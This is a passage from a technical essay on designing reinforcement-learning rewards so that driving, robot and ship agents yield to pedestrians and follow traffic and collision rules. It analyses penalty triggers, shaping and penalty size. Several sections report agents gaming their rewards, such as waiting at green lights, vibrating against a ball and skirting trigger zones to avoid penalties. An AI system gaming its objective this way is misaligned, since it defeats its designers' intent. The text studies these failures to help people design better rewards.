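CaRL has no separate term for yielding to pedestrians. The closest is a factor that halves the reward for the next 500 steps if the car's predicted path would hit something within one second. CaRL achieved a driving score of 64 on a CARLA benchmark, compared with 22 for Roach, an earlier reinforcement-learning driver, and hit far fewer pedestrians. But the researchers also changed the network and used 30 times as much training data, so these results don't show how much ending the episode contributed.

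Applied to a zebra crossing, this method would remove the period in which a car has already received the penalty and has no further reason to yield. But an agent whose episodes always ended when it entered the zone too late would never practise what to do next, and a real car in that position still has to deal with the pedestrian in front of it.

### Stopping the offender

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) train their first driving policy through self-play in which a car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light has its speed set to zero. The car stays in the simulation and still receives observations, but it becomes an obstacle to the other cars.

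Running a red light also brings a one-off penalty of random size, from 0 to 1, as in the Tartu reward of Sisask and colleagues. Reaching the goal gives the car 1 point. Stopping the car keeps it from reaching the goal, so the car loses up to another point. This deters even a car whose random penalty is close to zero.

Rowe and colleagues don't use this method for yielding, and it would have odd effects at a zebra crossing. A car stopped 4 m short would leave the pedestrian free to cross, as if it had yielded, while a car stopped on the crossing would block both the crossing and the traffic behind. Pedestrians in their simulator follow recorded paths, so they could not walk around the car. Other cars may get useful practice from the extra obstacles, but the car that failed to yield learns nothing about how to recover from its mistake.

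### Paying the car to comply

A designer can reward correct behaviour as well as penalise violations. *CORAL* (2026) describes an agent that loses many points for crossing a red light, and gains points for stopping correctly and for setting off again on green. The agent can then learn from every correct stop.

The agent may exploit the reward by collecting it over and over or seeking out situations that offer it. Roach, for example, gets points for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light, so it can easily earn points by standing there without any risk of a crash. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach sometimes learned to wait at green lights until they turned red again. Many of the trained agents later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably to improve their chances of reaching it on red.

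The same thing could happen at a zebra crossing. Suppose the Leeds car earned 5 points each time it stopped for a pedestrian. It loses 2 points during a stop lasting four units of time, so it would gain 3 overall. It could then roll forward half a metre, stop again and gain another 3. A designer could prevent this by using a reward machine, which records what stage a manoeuvre has reached, to give the reward only once per pedestrian. But the car could still gain by approaching slowly until a pedestrian arrived.

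*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) tries to balance the incentives by giving its agent a moderate reward for stopping correctly at a red light or pedestrian crossing and an equal penalty for stopping unnecessarily. The designer then has to define which stops are necessary, which at a zebra crossing means deciding who is waiting to cross. The thresholds were also hard to set. One approach made the agent stop too early, and when the researchers lowered the thresholds, the agent avoided the penalty entirely and learned to break the rules.

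Some designers reward the absence of an accident. Delavari and colleagues, for example, mention a small bonus for every step without a collision. If the episode has no time limit, a parked car can receive this bonus indefinitely. The survival bonus in CaRL doesn't have this problem, because every nuPlan episode lasts 15 seconds and the car can't extend it.

### Guiding the agent without changing its goal

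Designers often add rewards just to help an agent learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. Reward shaping can go wrong in the same way as rewarding compliance. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that gets extra reward for reaching the ball. It learns to vibrate against the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward avoids this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

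$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that adding this reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over an episode with n steps. Each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel, apart from those at the beginning and the end:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

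If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. An agent that goes round in a circle also gains nothing, because its gains and losses along the way cancel out.

The Leeds pedestrian's reward for progress nearly has this form, with distance across the road as the potential. A pedestrian that steps a metre forwards and then a metre back loses the reward it gained. The reward differs from the exact form because it leaves out the factor γ and the potential isn't zero at the end.

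A penalty for breaking a rule has the opposite purpose. The designer adds it to change the best policy, which might otherwise be to drive through. The Leeds penalty would fail to do this if it were written as a potential. If the potential were −30 while the car is in the zone with a pedestrian near, and 0 otherwise, then with γ = 0.995 the car would lose 29.85 points when it enters, gain 0.15 at every further step inside, and get 30 points back when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts add up to exactly zero, so the car would have no more reason to yield than without the penalty. The actual Leeds penalty does give the car a reason to yield, because the car never gets its points back.

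A designer could combine the two kinds of reward by using a one-off penalty for failing to yield and adding a potential that is higher when the car is moving slowly near an occupied crossing. The car would then get an immediate reward for braking and lose it when it sped up. This might help it discover yielding sooner, without letting it gain extra reward by stopping repeatedly.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that only potential-based additions to the reward are safe in general. According to *Reward Shaping*, this result depends on an assumption about the environment's dynamics. The intuition, according to Brown University, is that a safe extra reward must add up to zero around any cycle of states, at least without discounting.

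In a particular environment, reward changes that aren't potential-based can also leave the best policy unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that do. A penalty that isn't potential-based can therefore change what the car should do, but it may not. If the penalty is smaller than what the car gains by driving through, the best policy is still to drive through.

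## Where and when the penalty applies

The Leeds car loses 30 points only if it has just come within 5 m of the crossing while the pedestrian is near both the crossing and the kerb. The full set of conditions for a penalty is called its trigger. The agent learns only from the points it loses, so it can learn something other than yielding if a boundary in the trigger is badly placed. For some rules, though, the exact boundary hardly matters.

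### The parts of a trigger

A trigger usually has four parts. The first is the trigger zone, a region of space such as the last 5 m before a crossing. The second is a set of conditions on the other road user, such as being near the kerb or walking towards the road. The third is a set of conditions on the agent, such as moving faster than walking pace. The fourth is when the code checks the other three, which could be on entry to the zone, at every time step, or when the agent crosses a line.

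Leaving out a condition makes the trigger broader. For example, if the code checks at every step and has no condition on the car's speed, it also penalises a car that has stopped inside the zone to let the pedestrian pass.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm penalizes lawful conduct, and a miss leaves a breach of the rule unpenalized. Moving a boundary on where or when the penalty applies usually makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common.

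Suppose a designer wants to penalise breaches of the binding British duty, which begins when the pedestrian is on the carriageway. The code checks once, when the car is 5 m from the crossing, and gives the penalty if the pedestrian is within a set distance of the kerb. If the car continues at speed v and the pedestrian walks towards the road at 1.4 m/s from a distance d, the pedestrian gets there first when

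$$\frac{d}{1.4} < \frac{5}{v}, \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{7}{v}$$

On a simple reading of the regulation, the car then breaches its duty by driving on. The table compares two possible boundaries.

| Car's speed | Breach if the pedestrian is within | Boundary 1 m from the kerb | Boundary 3 m from the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 2.8 m | Misses from 1 to 2.8 m | False alarms from 2.8 to 3 m |
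| 5 m/s | 1.4 m | Misses from 1 to 1.4 m | False alarms from 1.4 to 3 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.7 m | False alarms from 0.7 to 1 m | False alarms from 0.7 to 3 m |

The 3 m boundary in the Leeds model catches every breach in the table, but it also penalises many cars that would have reached the crossing first. Whether these penalties are false alarms depends on the standard. A designer who wants the car to follow the Highway Code's advice about people waiting to cross might want most of them.

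Comparing the two arrival times would work better than any fixed distance. It removes both kinds of error here, but only because the car and the pedestrian each keep a constant speed. A pedestrian who stops at the kerb to let the car pass would still cause a false alarm. The code could instead check whether anyone is on the crossing when the car enters it, which requires no prediction. But then, as with the binding duty itself, a car could avoid the penalty by approaching too fast for anyone to step out.

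Missed breaches are especially dangerous in reinforcement learning. A trigger might miss only 2% of breaches in ordinary traffic, but if those breaches save time, training can teach the agent to commit them far more often. False alarms can teach the agent to crawl or stop needlessly.

### Passing on the right

A robot that moves among pedestrians has to follow customs as well as avoid collisions. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) taught simulated agents to pass oncoming people on the right and overtake on the left. They argued that it is hard to describe exactly how people pass and overtake each other, but easy to describe violations.

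Their penalty for passing on the wrong side applies when the other agent is in the set

$$S_{\text{pass}} = \{\, d_g > 3,\;\; 1 < x < 4,\;\; -2 < y < 0,\;\; |\Delta| > 135^\circ \,\}$$

Here x is how far ahead the other agent is, in metres, along the line to the learner's goal, and y is how far it is to the left, so negative values are on the right. The angle Δ is the difference between the two agents' headings, and d_g is the learner's distance from its goal. The learner loses points when another agent is coming towards it in a box that runs from 1 m to 4 m ahead and extends 2 m to its right. The condition on d_g switches the penalty off near the goal, presumably because the learner may have to cut across another agent's path to get there.

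A similar set covers overtaking. It contains slower agents up to 3 m ahead and up to 1 m to the left that are heading within 45° of the learner's direction. A third set covers crossing paths. The code checks all three at every step, but only for the closest neighbour, so it misses violations involving agents farther away.

Chen and colleagues considered training to have converged when the agents behaved as intended in all the validation tests. This happened within 700 episodes with the original penalty sets, but took 1,250 with sets 30% smaller. Larger sets could make training unstable or stop it from converging. When training did converge, the size of the sets had little effect on the final policy. The researchers explain that the desired behaviour lies outside the sets, so an agent that has learned it no longer incurs the penalty, regardless of exactly where the boundary is.

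Besides applying the penalty, the researchers sometimes reflected the agents' paths during training, turning a pass on the left into a pass on the right, to get the agents to try the other side. Without this step, agents could still be passing on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes.

Some passing habits emerged without a rule to follow or any penalty for breaking a norm. Two identical agents that had to swap places passed each other on the right, and still did so when the researchers moved their starting positions slightly. Agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. Both agents learned from the same policy and only needed to make compatible choices. According to Chen and colleagues, the habit that emerged depended largely on how the network was initialized and on the random situations it trained on.

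They then compared policies trained with and without the penalty on 200 random encounters between two agents:

| Training | Passed on the right | Overtook on the left | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm penalty | 90% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| Right-hand norm | 98% | 83% | 0.31 s |
| Left-hand norm | 2% | 14% | 0.30 s |

The extra time is the delay compared with going straight to the goal at the preferred speed. The left-hand results are the best evidence that the penalty works, because the agents would otherwise have passed on the right. For the same reason, the right-hand penalty mainly changed how they overtook.

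These percentages come from a test that defines a violation almost the same way as the training does. The researchers counted an agent as violating a norm if it spent more than half a second in the corresponding penalty set, so an agent that had learned to skirt the edge of a set would look compliant. They also ran a real robot among pedestrians on a university campus, where about ten people a minute came within 2 m of it. A safety driver never had to intervene in ten runs, but the researchers describe how well the robot followed the norms only in general terms. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) compared more than 100 studies and found no standard measures of social behaviour.

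An even rougher trigger can produce the same customs. *SRL-ORCA* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2023) drew a lopsided hexagon around each small robot and deducted 2 points from both robots whenever their hexagons overlapped, compared with 15 for a collision between robots. The hexagon reaches 12.6 cm to the left of the robot's centre and 18.2 cm to the right. To avoid the penalty, two oncoming robots need about 25 cm between their centres if they keep right, so that their left sides face each other, and about 36 cm if they keep left.

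A robot on the wrong side can avoid the penalty by leaving another 11 cm of space, but keeping right is easier. In corridor tests with two robots, the learned policy kept right in 93% of encounters and always overtook on the left. A version with an added safety system kept right in 95% and also always overtook on the left. Qin and colleagues also ran eight robots through a crossroads, where giving way matters more, but didn't report how often they followed the norms there.

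### Sectors around a ship

At sea, the duty to give way depends on the direction from which another ship approaches. Under the international collision regulations, or COLREGs, a give-way ship must alter course noticeably, while a stand-on ship must keep its course and speed. Two ships meeting head-on must both turn right. If their paths cross, the ship with the other on its right must give way. An overtaking ship must always keep clear.

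The regulations define overtaking as approaching from more than 22.5° behind the other ship's beam, the line straight out to its side. Since the beam is 90° from the bow, this puts the border at 112.5°. They give no angle for a head-on meeting, only courses that are "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal", so a designer has to choose one. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, used these sectors to train a simulated tanker:

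| Encounter | Where the other ship is | Other ship's heading, clockwise from the tanker's | What the tanker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | Within 5° of the bow | 175° to 185° | Turn right |
| Crossing from the right | 5° to 112.5° to the right | 185° to 292.5° | Turn right and avoid crossing ahead |
| Crossing from the left | 5° to 112.5° to the left | 67.5° to 175° | Keep course |
| Overtaking | Ahead, with the tanker more than 112.5° from the other ship's bow | Within 67.5° of the tanker's | Keep clear on either side |

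Overtaking also requires the tanker to be faster. At every three-second step, the tanker loses points if it is turning left in a head-on meeting or a crossing from the right, unless the ships have already passed their closest point. The regulations require a right turn in a head-on meeting, but a tanker that holds its course loses no points under this term. Only a separate penalty for collision risk gives it a reason to turn.

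A border between sectors matters most where the duties on either side differ. Moving the border between a head-on meeting and a crossing from the right changes little, because the tanker should turn right in both cases. Moving the border on the left of the bow changes a lot. *Staying on Spec* (2026) describes a ship-monitoring system whose head-on sector extends 10° to each side. When a ship approaches from 7° to the left, the tanker should turn right according to that system but keep its course according to Waltz and Okhrin.

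At the overtaking border, the duty to give way passes from one ship to the other. A fast ship that approaches from 110° to the right of a slower ship's bow is crossing, so the slower ship must give way. From 115°, the fast ship is overtaking and must keep clear. Professional Mariner's *Danger lurks to starboard II* describes danger for human crews as concentrated at the same two borders of the crossing sector.

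Sectors can also leave gaps. Suppose two equally fast ships are on a collision course, each at an angle α from the other's bow. Their headings then differ by 180° + 2α. If the other ship is 4° to the right of the tanker's bow, its heading differs from the tanker's by 188°. That difference is too large for the encounter to count as head-on, and the 4° bearing is too small for it to count as a crossing. The encounter fits no row of the table, so there is no penalty for turning left. For equal speeds, this happens whenever α is between 2.5° and 5°.

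The gap did no obvious harm in testing. Two of the 24 single-ship tests appear to begin inside it, and the tanker avoided a collision in all 24. The penalty for collision risk probably helped, since it applies in every direction.

Where the border between encounter types is uncertain, the regulations allow some unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid missing a necessary one. Under the American text of Rule 13 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a ship in doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is. Rule 14, reproduced in *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), requires the same assumption for head-on meetings. A designer could copy this by making the give-way sectors slightly too large and letting them overlap.

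A ship's own manoeuvre can also change the type of encounter. If the tanker meets a ship exactly head-on and turns 6° to the right, the other ship is then 6° to the left and the encounter counts as a crossing from the left. The tanker should then keep its course, but if it turns back 1°, the encounter is head-on again. The regulations prevent this for overtaking, because a later change of bearing does not relieve the overtaking ship of its duty until it is "finally past and clear".

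Code can keep a ship's role stable by storing it. The system in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) has different thresholds for taking on a role and for giving it up, so a ship near a threshold does not switch back and forth. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes a rule that counts an encounter only after it has lasted for a set time. This filters out brief false alarms, but it also delays the duty and may miss short encounters.

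*COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues, 2020) makes the penalty depend on the other ship's distance and speed of approach, rather than switching it on and off. But it uses different weights for ships to the left, to the right and behind, so the penalty still jumps at the borders between these areas. With the published values, when a ship 300 m away moves from just right of the bow to just left of it, the penalty falls by 45% if the ship has no speed towards the agent and rises by 35% if it is approaching at 1 m/s.

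The trained ship turned right in head-on meetings and passed behind most crossing ships, but it crossed ahead, with a good margin, of ships approaching from more than 45° off the bow. The designers did not choose this angle, and the penalty has no boundary there. Presumably, the behaviour changed at 45° because passing behind began to lose the agent more reward than it avoided in penalties.

All these sectors describe encounters between two ships. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that the COLREGs do not explicitly cover encounters between three or more, where a ship may have to give way to one neighbour and hold its course for another. This problem is easier at a zebra crossing, because a car that stops for one pedestrian has usually stopped for all of them.

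### A virtual vehicle at the stop line

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi simulate a car on a road with two sets of traffic lights and a pedestrian crossing without lights. Once a second, the car changes its speed by up to 3 m/s. Within set distances of a red light or an occupied crossing, it loses points for failing to brake or stop. The original distances made the car stop too early, but it broke the rules when the researchers shortened them.

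They don't report the distances, but a good one would be hard to find because stopping distance depends on speed. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs v²/6 metres to stop, which is 32 m at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and 4 m at 18 km/h (5 m/s). If the penalty for not braking starts at 32 m, a slow car has to brake long before it needs to. If it starts at 4 m, it starts too late for a fast car to stop.

The one-second steps may have made the penalty easier to avoid. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 14 m between checks, so it could be 11 m before the line at one check and 3 m past it at the next. It would not be in a 10 m trigger zone at either check. The researchers don't say how their car avoided the penalty, so this is only one possibility.

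Their solution was to place an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line whenever the light turned yellow or red or the system detected a pedestrian. The car then approaches the line as it would approach a stationary vehicle. The reward already included a penalty for getting too close to the vehicle in front, based on the time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. Below two seconds, the penalty is

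$$2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{time to collision}}{2}\right)$$

For a car travelling at 10 m/s, the penalty starts 20 m from the line and reaches −1.4 points at 10 m and −2.8 at 5 m. At 5 m/s, it starts 10 m from the line. Because the starting distance depends on the car's speed and the penalty grows gradually, the car can reduce the penalty at any point by braking.

The virtual vehicle shows where the car should stop but not when it has to. Someone still has to decide which pedestrians the car must yield to and when the virtual vehicle should disappear. If the virtual vehicle appears when the car is 5 m away and travelling at 10 m/s, the car cannot avoid a penalty. The agent also learns less with this method, because hand-written code recognises the duty to yield and the agent only has to stop behind an obstacle.

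The researchers tested the car in a fast mode and a comfortable mode, with 25 runs each, in traffic of 450 to 1,350 vehicles an hour, and it had no collisions. Even if the runs were independent, 25 without a collision would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% per run, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, the results don't include how often the car yielded or ran a red light, so a car that failed to yield to a pedestrian but didn't hit them would have the same record. The researchers also didn't publish figures for the earlier version with distance thresholds, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The car had one lane and no steering, so it could not have driven around the virtual vehicle.

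### When the boundary has to be exact

Chen and colleagues wrote that the specification of a norm violation "need not be precise". Their own task gave good evidence for this, since making the penalty sets 30% smaller only slowed training. But when Braoui and colleagues made their trigger distances smaller, the car learned to break the rules. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the learning method and probably the size of the reduction, but the most likely explanation for the different results is what the agent gains by disobeying.

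Suppose an agent loses Δ points by obeying a rule, P by breaking it openly, and δ by skirting the conditions that trigger the penalty. The agent obeys only if Δ is smaller than both P and δ. For a rule about which side to pass on, Δ is usually close to zero because passing on the left and passing on the right take about the same time. Almost any penalty in roughly the right place will then break the tie, and the agent has no reason to look for a gap in the trigger.

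Even in the work of Chen and colleagues, the tie is not always exact, because the path on one side is often shorter in random encounters. Their agents sometimes took the shorter path despite the penalty. With four agents instead of two, the right-hand policy passed on the correct side 88% of the time and followed the norm for crossing paths 71% of the time. The researchers attribute such violations to the trade-off between saving time and following the norm.

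Yielding at a crossing usually takes noticeably longer than driving on. The right-hand norm delayed an agent by an average of 0.04 s in two-agent encounters, but a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s needs 2.5 s to cross a 3.5 m lane. A driver who waits loses that time plus the time spent braking and speeding up again, so even an awkward way to avoid triggering the penalty may be worth taking. For example, some of the Tartu cars avoided red lights by driving in the oncoming lane.

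A larger penalty does not close such a gap. With the 1 m boundary in the earlier example, a car travelling at 5 m/s can enter the zone while a pedestrian is 1.2 m from the kerb. The pedestrian reaches the road just before the car reaches the crossing, and has to stop to let it pass. The car has failed to yield, but the penalty does not apply, whether it is set at 30 points or 3,000.

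## How large the penalty must be

If time in the Leeds model is measured in seconds, the car loses 0.5 points for each second it waits, so the 30-point penalty makes yielding the better choice for delays of up to 60 seconds.

### How long the Leeds car will wait

The 60-second figure leaves out the discount factor of 0.995 per step. Including it requires knowing the length of a step, which Wang and colleagues don't state. A tenth of a second is a reasonable assumption, because an earlier model from Leeds used that value in *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024).

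Suppose a car that doesn't yield enters the zone at 4 s and passes the crossing at 5 s. Its arrival reward is 40 − 0.5 × 5 = 37.5 points, which it receives ten steps after the penalty. At the moment of entry, driving through is therefore worth

$$0.995^{10} \times 37.5 - 30 \approx 5.7$$

If the car holds back and arrives D seconds later, it avoids the penalty, and its arrival reward is worth

$$0.995^{10 + 10D} \times (37.5 - 0.5D)$$

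This comes to 9.6 points for a delay of 20 s and falls to 5.7 at the break-even delay of about 27.6 s. Discounting has cut it by more than half. At first, the car loses about 0.5 points per second of waiting through the arrival formula and 1.8 through discounting. Most of its incentive to hurry therefore comes from the discount factor γ, which designers often choose to help training rather than to reflect how much a driver's time is worth.

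The break-even delay depends on the assumed step length. It would be 19 s with steps of 0.05 s and 39 s with steps of 0.2 s. Wang and colleagues also give no unit for t. If t is measured in steps of 0.1 s instead of seconds, even the undiscounted break-even delay is only 6 s.

The same calculation for other penalties, with t in seconds and steps of 0.1 s, gives these break-even delays:

| Penalty | Without discounting | With discounting |
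|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20 s | 5 s |
| 20 points | 40 s | 13 s |
| 30 points | 60 s | 28 s |
| 35 points | 70 s | 54 s |
| 36 points | 72 s | No limit |

The limit disappears at 36 points because the arrival reward is worth 35.7 points when the car enters the zone. With a larger penalty, driving through has a negative return, and the car would get a higher return by standing still forever.

A penalty of 30 points is ample for a single pedestrian, who needs about 2.5 s to cross the lane. A steady stream of people leaving a station could easily hold up a car for more than 28 s, but the Leeds model never has more than one pedestrian.

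The risk of a collision makes the car more patient. If driving through carries a probability p of hitting the pedestrian at the moment the car would have arrived, it is worth

$$0.995^{10} \times (37.5 - 77.5p) - 30$$

With a 1% collision risk, the break-even delay rises to about 30 s, and with a 5% risk to 42 s. If the risk exceeds 7.7%, the car would wait indefinitely. Without the yielding penalty, the 40-point collision penalty would be a weak deterrent. The car would accept a collision risk of up to 8.4%, or about one in twelve, to save three seconds.

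### The collision risk that published rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, made similar calculations for published driving rewards. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information to compare crashing halfway to the destination with staying parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return.

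They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If a successful drive has return C, a crash has return A and staying parked has return B, the two choices are equal when the probability p of success satisfies

$$B = pC + (1-p)A$$

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash at 2,000 times that rate and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing game, and they say it should not be judged by real-world standards.

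For the Leeds reward, with the same 5 s arrival and no discounting, the formula gives 0 = 37.5p − 40(1 − p), so p is 0.52. Staying put scores higher than crashing, but the car would still set off with a 48% chance of a collision. The simulated pedestrian in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, which gains 40 points for crossing and loses 120 for being hit, would accept a 25% chance if lost time is ignored. Both are models of how people behave, and neither was meant to control a real car. To make the Leeds car refuse any crossing with more than a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the designer would need a collision penalty of about 37.5 million points.

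Designers seldom base these numbers on how much risk is acceptable. Designers told Knox and colleagues how they had set the rewards in eight publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Wang and colleagues likewise chose the 40 points for arrival after initial tests.

Later work has tried to penalise danger before a crash happens. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, added a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles and obstacles, given their speeds. At simulated intersections without traffic lights, this reduced collisions from 35.5% to 19.6% of test drives in the lightest traffic and from 62.7% to 38.8% in the heaviest. These rates are still far too high for a real road, but the experiment shows that a bigger crash penalty isn't the only way to reduce collisions.

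The paper's reward places traffic rules above progress, but a car can still offset the penalty for breaking a rule by driving fast. Each step spent breaking a rule loses 1 point, and each step at top speed earns 1 point. The reward doesn't cover yielding to pedestrians.

### Penalties for hitting pedestrians and vehicles

Some rewards penalise hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a vehicle. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, deduct 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle. If nothing else differed, their car would swerve to avoid a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian if swerving carried less than a 15% chance of hitting a vehicle.

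A fixed penalty per collision doesn't reflect how badly anyone would be hurt. Li and Okhrin therefore also estimate harm from the speeds and masses involved. In their formula, each party's effective collision speed is proportional to the other's share of the combined mass. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's effective speed is 95% of the impact speed and the car's is 5%. Sisask and colleagues instead multiply their penalty for hitting another vehicle by 1 + 0.1v, where v is the car's speed in m/s, so the penalty doubles at 10 m/s.

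Raising the penalty for hitting pedestrians makes a car keep a safer distance from them, but it does not teach the duty to yield, because a car that drives past someone waiting safely at the kerb does not incur that penalty.

### Whether a large enough penalty amounts to a duty

If paying a penalty is never worthwhile, an agent might behave just as it would under a duty. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* applies this reasoning to crashes, with a collision penalty meant to be large enough to dominate every other objective. For traffic rules, the argument runs as follows:

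1. The agent maximises its return.
2. The penalty applies to every breach of the rule and to nothing else.
3. The penalty is greater than anything the agent could gain from a breach.
4. Therefore the agent never commits a breach that it could have avoided.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is how nearly a real training setup can satisfy them.

In Leeds, a penalty of 36 points is enough to exceed every possible gain, but that number depends on the rest of the reward. If the designer doubled the reward for arriving, the car would again gain more by avoiding a long wait than it would lose from a 36-point penalty. If a car loses points for every moment it stands still, without discounting or a time limit, no finite penalty is enough.

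A designer can also remove the reward an agent would gain by breaking a rule. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model that takes camera images and written instructions and outputs throttle and steering. Each applicable rule from the Highway Code scores +1 if the model's action satisfies it and −1 if not, and the reward averages these scores. The only other substantial term penalises departures from what an expert driver did. The reward has no term for reaching the destination, so the car has no direct incentive to hurry past a pedestrian.

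The best version raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%, and the researchers observed no violations of the yielding check. However, they tested single actions on recorded simulator data and did not let the model drive. An action passes the yielding check if it starts to slow the car when it should, so the result doesn't show whether the car would have let the pedestrian cross.

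The assumption that the agent maximises its return is only approximately true. Soft Actor-Critic, the training method in the Leeds study, rewards some randomness so that the agent keeps exploring. The agent also learns from limited experience. Wang and colleagues trained on batches of 8,192 steps, and a situation that occurs once in 100,000 steps would appear in only about 8% of those batches.

A larger penalty does not make rare events more common in training. If a breach costs P points and happens with probability p at each crossing, the average loss per crossing is pP, and its standard deviation is

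$$P\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The expected loss and the error in estimating it both grow in proportion to P, so the agent needs just as many crossings to estimate the loss to within, say, 10%. But the error grows relative to the rest of the reward. With p = 0.001 and P = 30, the average loss over 1,000 crossings has a standard error of 0.03 points. With P = 30,000, the standard error is 30 points, which is nearly as large as the arrival reward and can obscure what the agent should be learning about speed and timing.

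The penalty must also apply exactly when the agent breaks the rule. Increasing its size does not catch violations that the trigger misses, and it makes wrongly penalising lawful behaviour more harmful. For example, if a car is penalised for being near a pedestrian, it will wait longer as the penalty rises, even when it could lawfully pass well before the pedestrian reaches the kerb.

Breaches that are unavoidable at normal speed have a similar effect. Suppose one approach in 1,000 at normal speed ends with a pedestrian stepping out too late for the car to stop, and that crawling would prevent this. With a 30-point penalty, the expected loss is 0.03 points, so if each second of delay loses 0.5 points, the car would accept a delay of only 0.06 s. With a penalty of 3,000 points it would accept 6 s, and with 30,000 points, a minute. Whether this is over-cautious depends on the standard applied.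 The judge in *Kozimor v Adey* expected drivers to approach slowly enough to stop for anyone.

Early in training, large penalties can also teach an agent to avoid driving, which is why Jaeger and colleagues kept theirs small. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection to realistic collision penalties. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its full value as the agent improves. Both methods seem suitable for yielding penalties too, if training continues long enough at the full penalty.

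Raising a penalty may have no effect when the agent already has little to gain from breaking the rule. Sisask and colleagues found that increasing the penalty for leaving the road made no difference once its coefficient exceeded 0.25.

### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the law and economics scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions. A price is what people pay to do something permitted, such as parking at a meter, while a sanction is a detriment imposed for doing something forbidden. A price typically rises smoothly with the amount of the activity, but a sanction adds an abrupt penalty at the point where conduct becomes unlawful.

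According to Cooter, officials who use prices need to know how much harm an activity does, while officials who use sanctions need to know which conduct to forbid. The exact size of the sanction matters less, because most people will obey the law if the sanction is large.

The Leeds penalty has the form of a sanction, since the car's return drops by 30 points at the edge of the zone. For waits of a few seconds, it also works like one, and raising it from 30 points to 35 would not change the best policy. For a wait of 40 s, it works like a price, and the best policy is to accept the penalty at 30 points but wait at 35. Unlike a person, who may also refuse to break a rule because it is a rule, the car responds only to its total return.

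People can also treat a sanction as a price. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. One of the researchers' explanations was that parents had felt obliged not to impose on the teachers, and the fine turned the teachers' extra time into something parents could buy.

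This result does not transfer directly to an agent trained from scratch, which has no sense of obligation for a fine to displace. For such an agent, a simple proof rules out the day-care effect. Let R be the expected return from everything except the penalty, and B the expected number of penalties. Suppose policy 1 is the best when each penalty is P₁, and policy 2 is the best when it is P₂, which is larger. Since each policy is at least as good as the other at its own penalty,

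$$R_1 - P_1B_1 \ge R_2 - P_1B_2 \quad\text{and}\quad R_2 - P_2B_2 \ge R_1 - P_2B_1$$

Adding the two inequalities and simplifying gives

$$(P_2 - P_1)(B_1 - B_2) \ge 0$$

so B₂ cannot be greater than B₁. Raising the penalty, or introducing one where there was none, never makes the best policy incur it more often.

The proof assumes that training finds the best policy and that other road users behave the same way in both cases. In Leeds, the pedestrian is also learning and may respond to the car's new behaviour. The proof is also about the number of penalties, which may differ from the number of breaches. A model that first learned to imitate human drivers, like the one Dagda and colleagues trained, is a little more like the parents, because it starts with a tendency to yield that further training could weaken. But that tendency would weaken because the new reward favoured other actions, not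 because a fine had changed the meaning of yielding.

### Capping the rate of breaches

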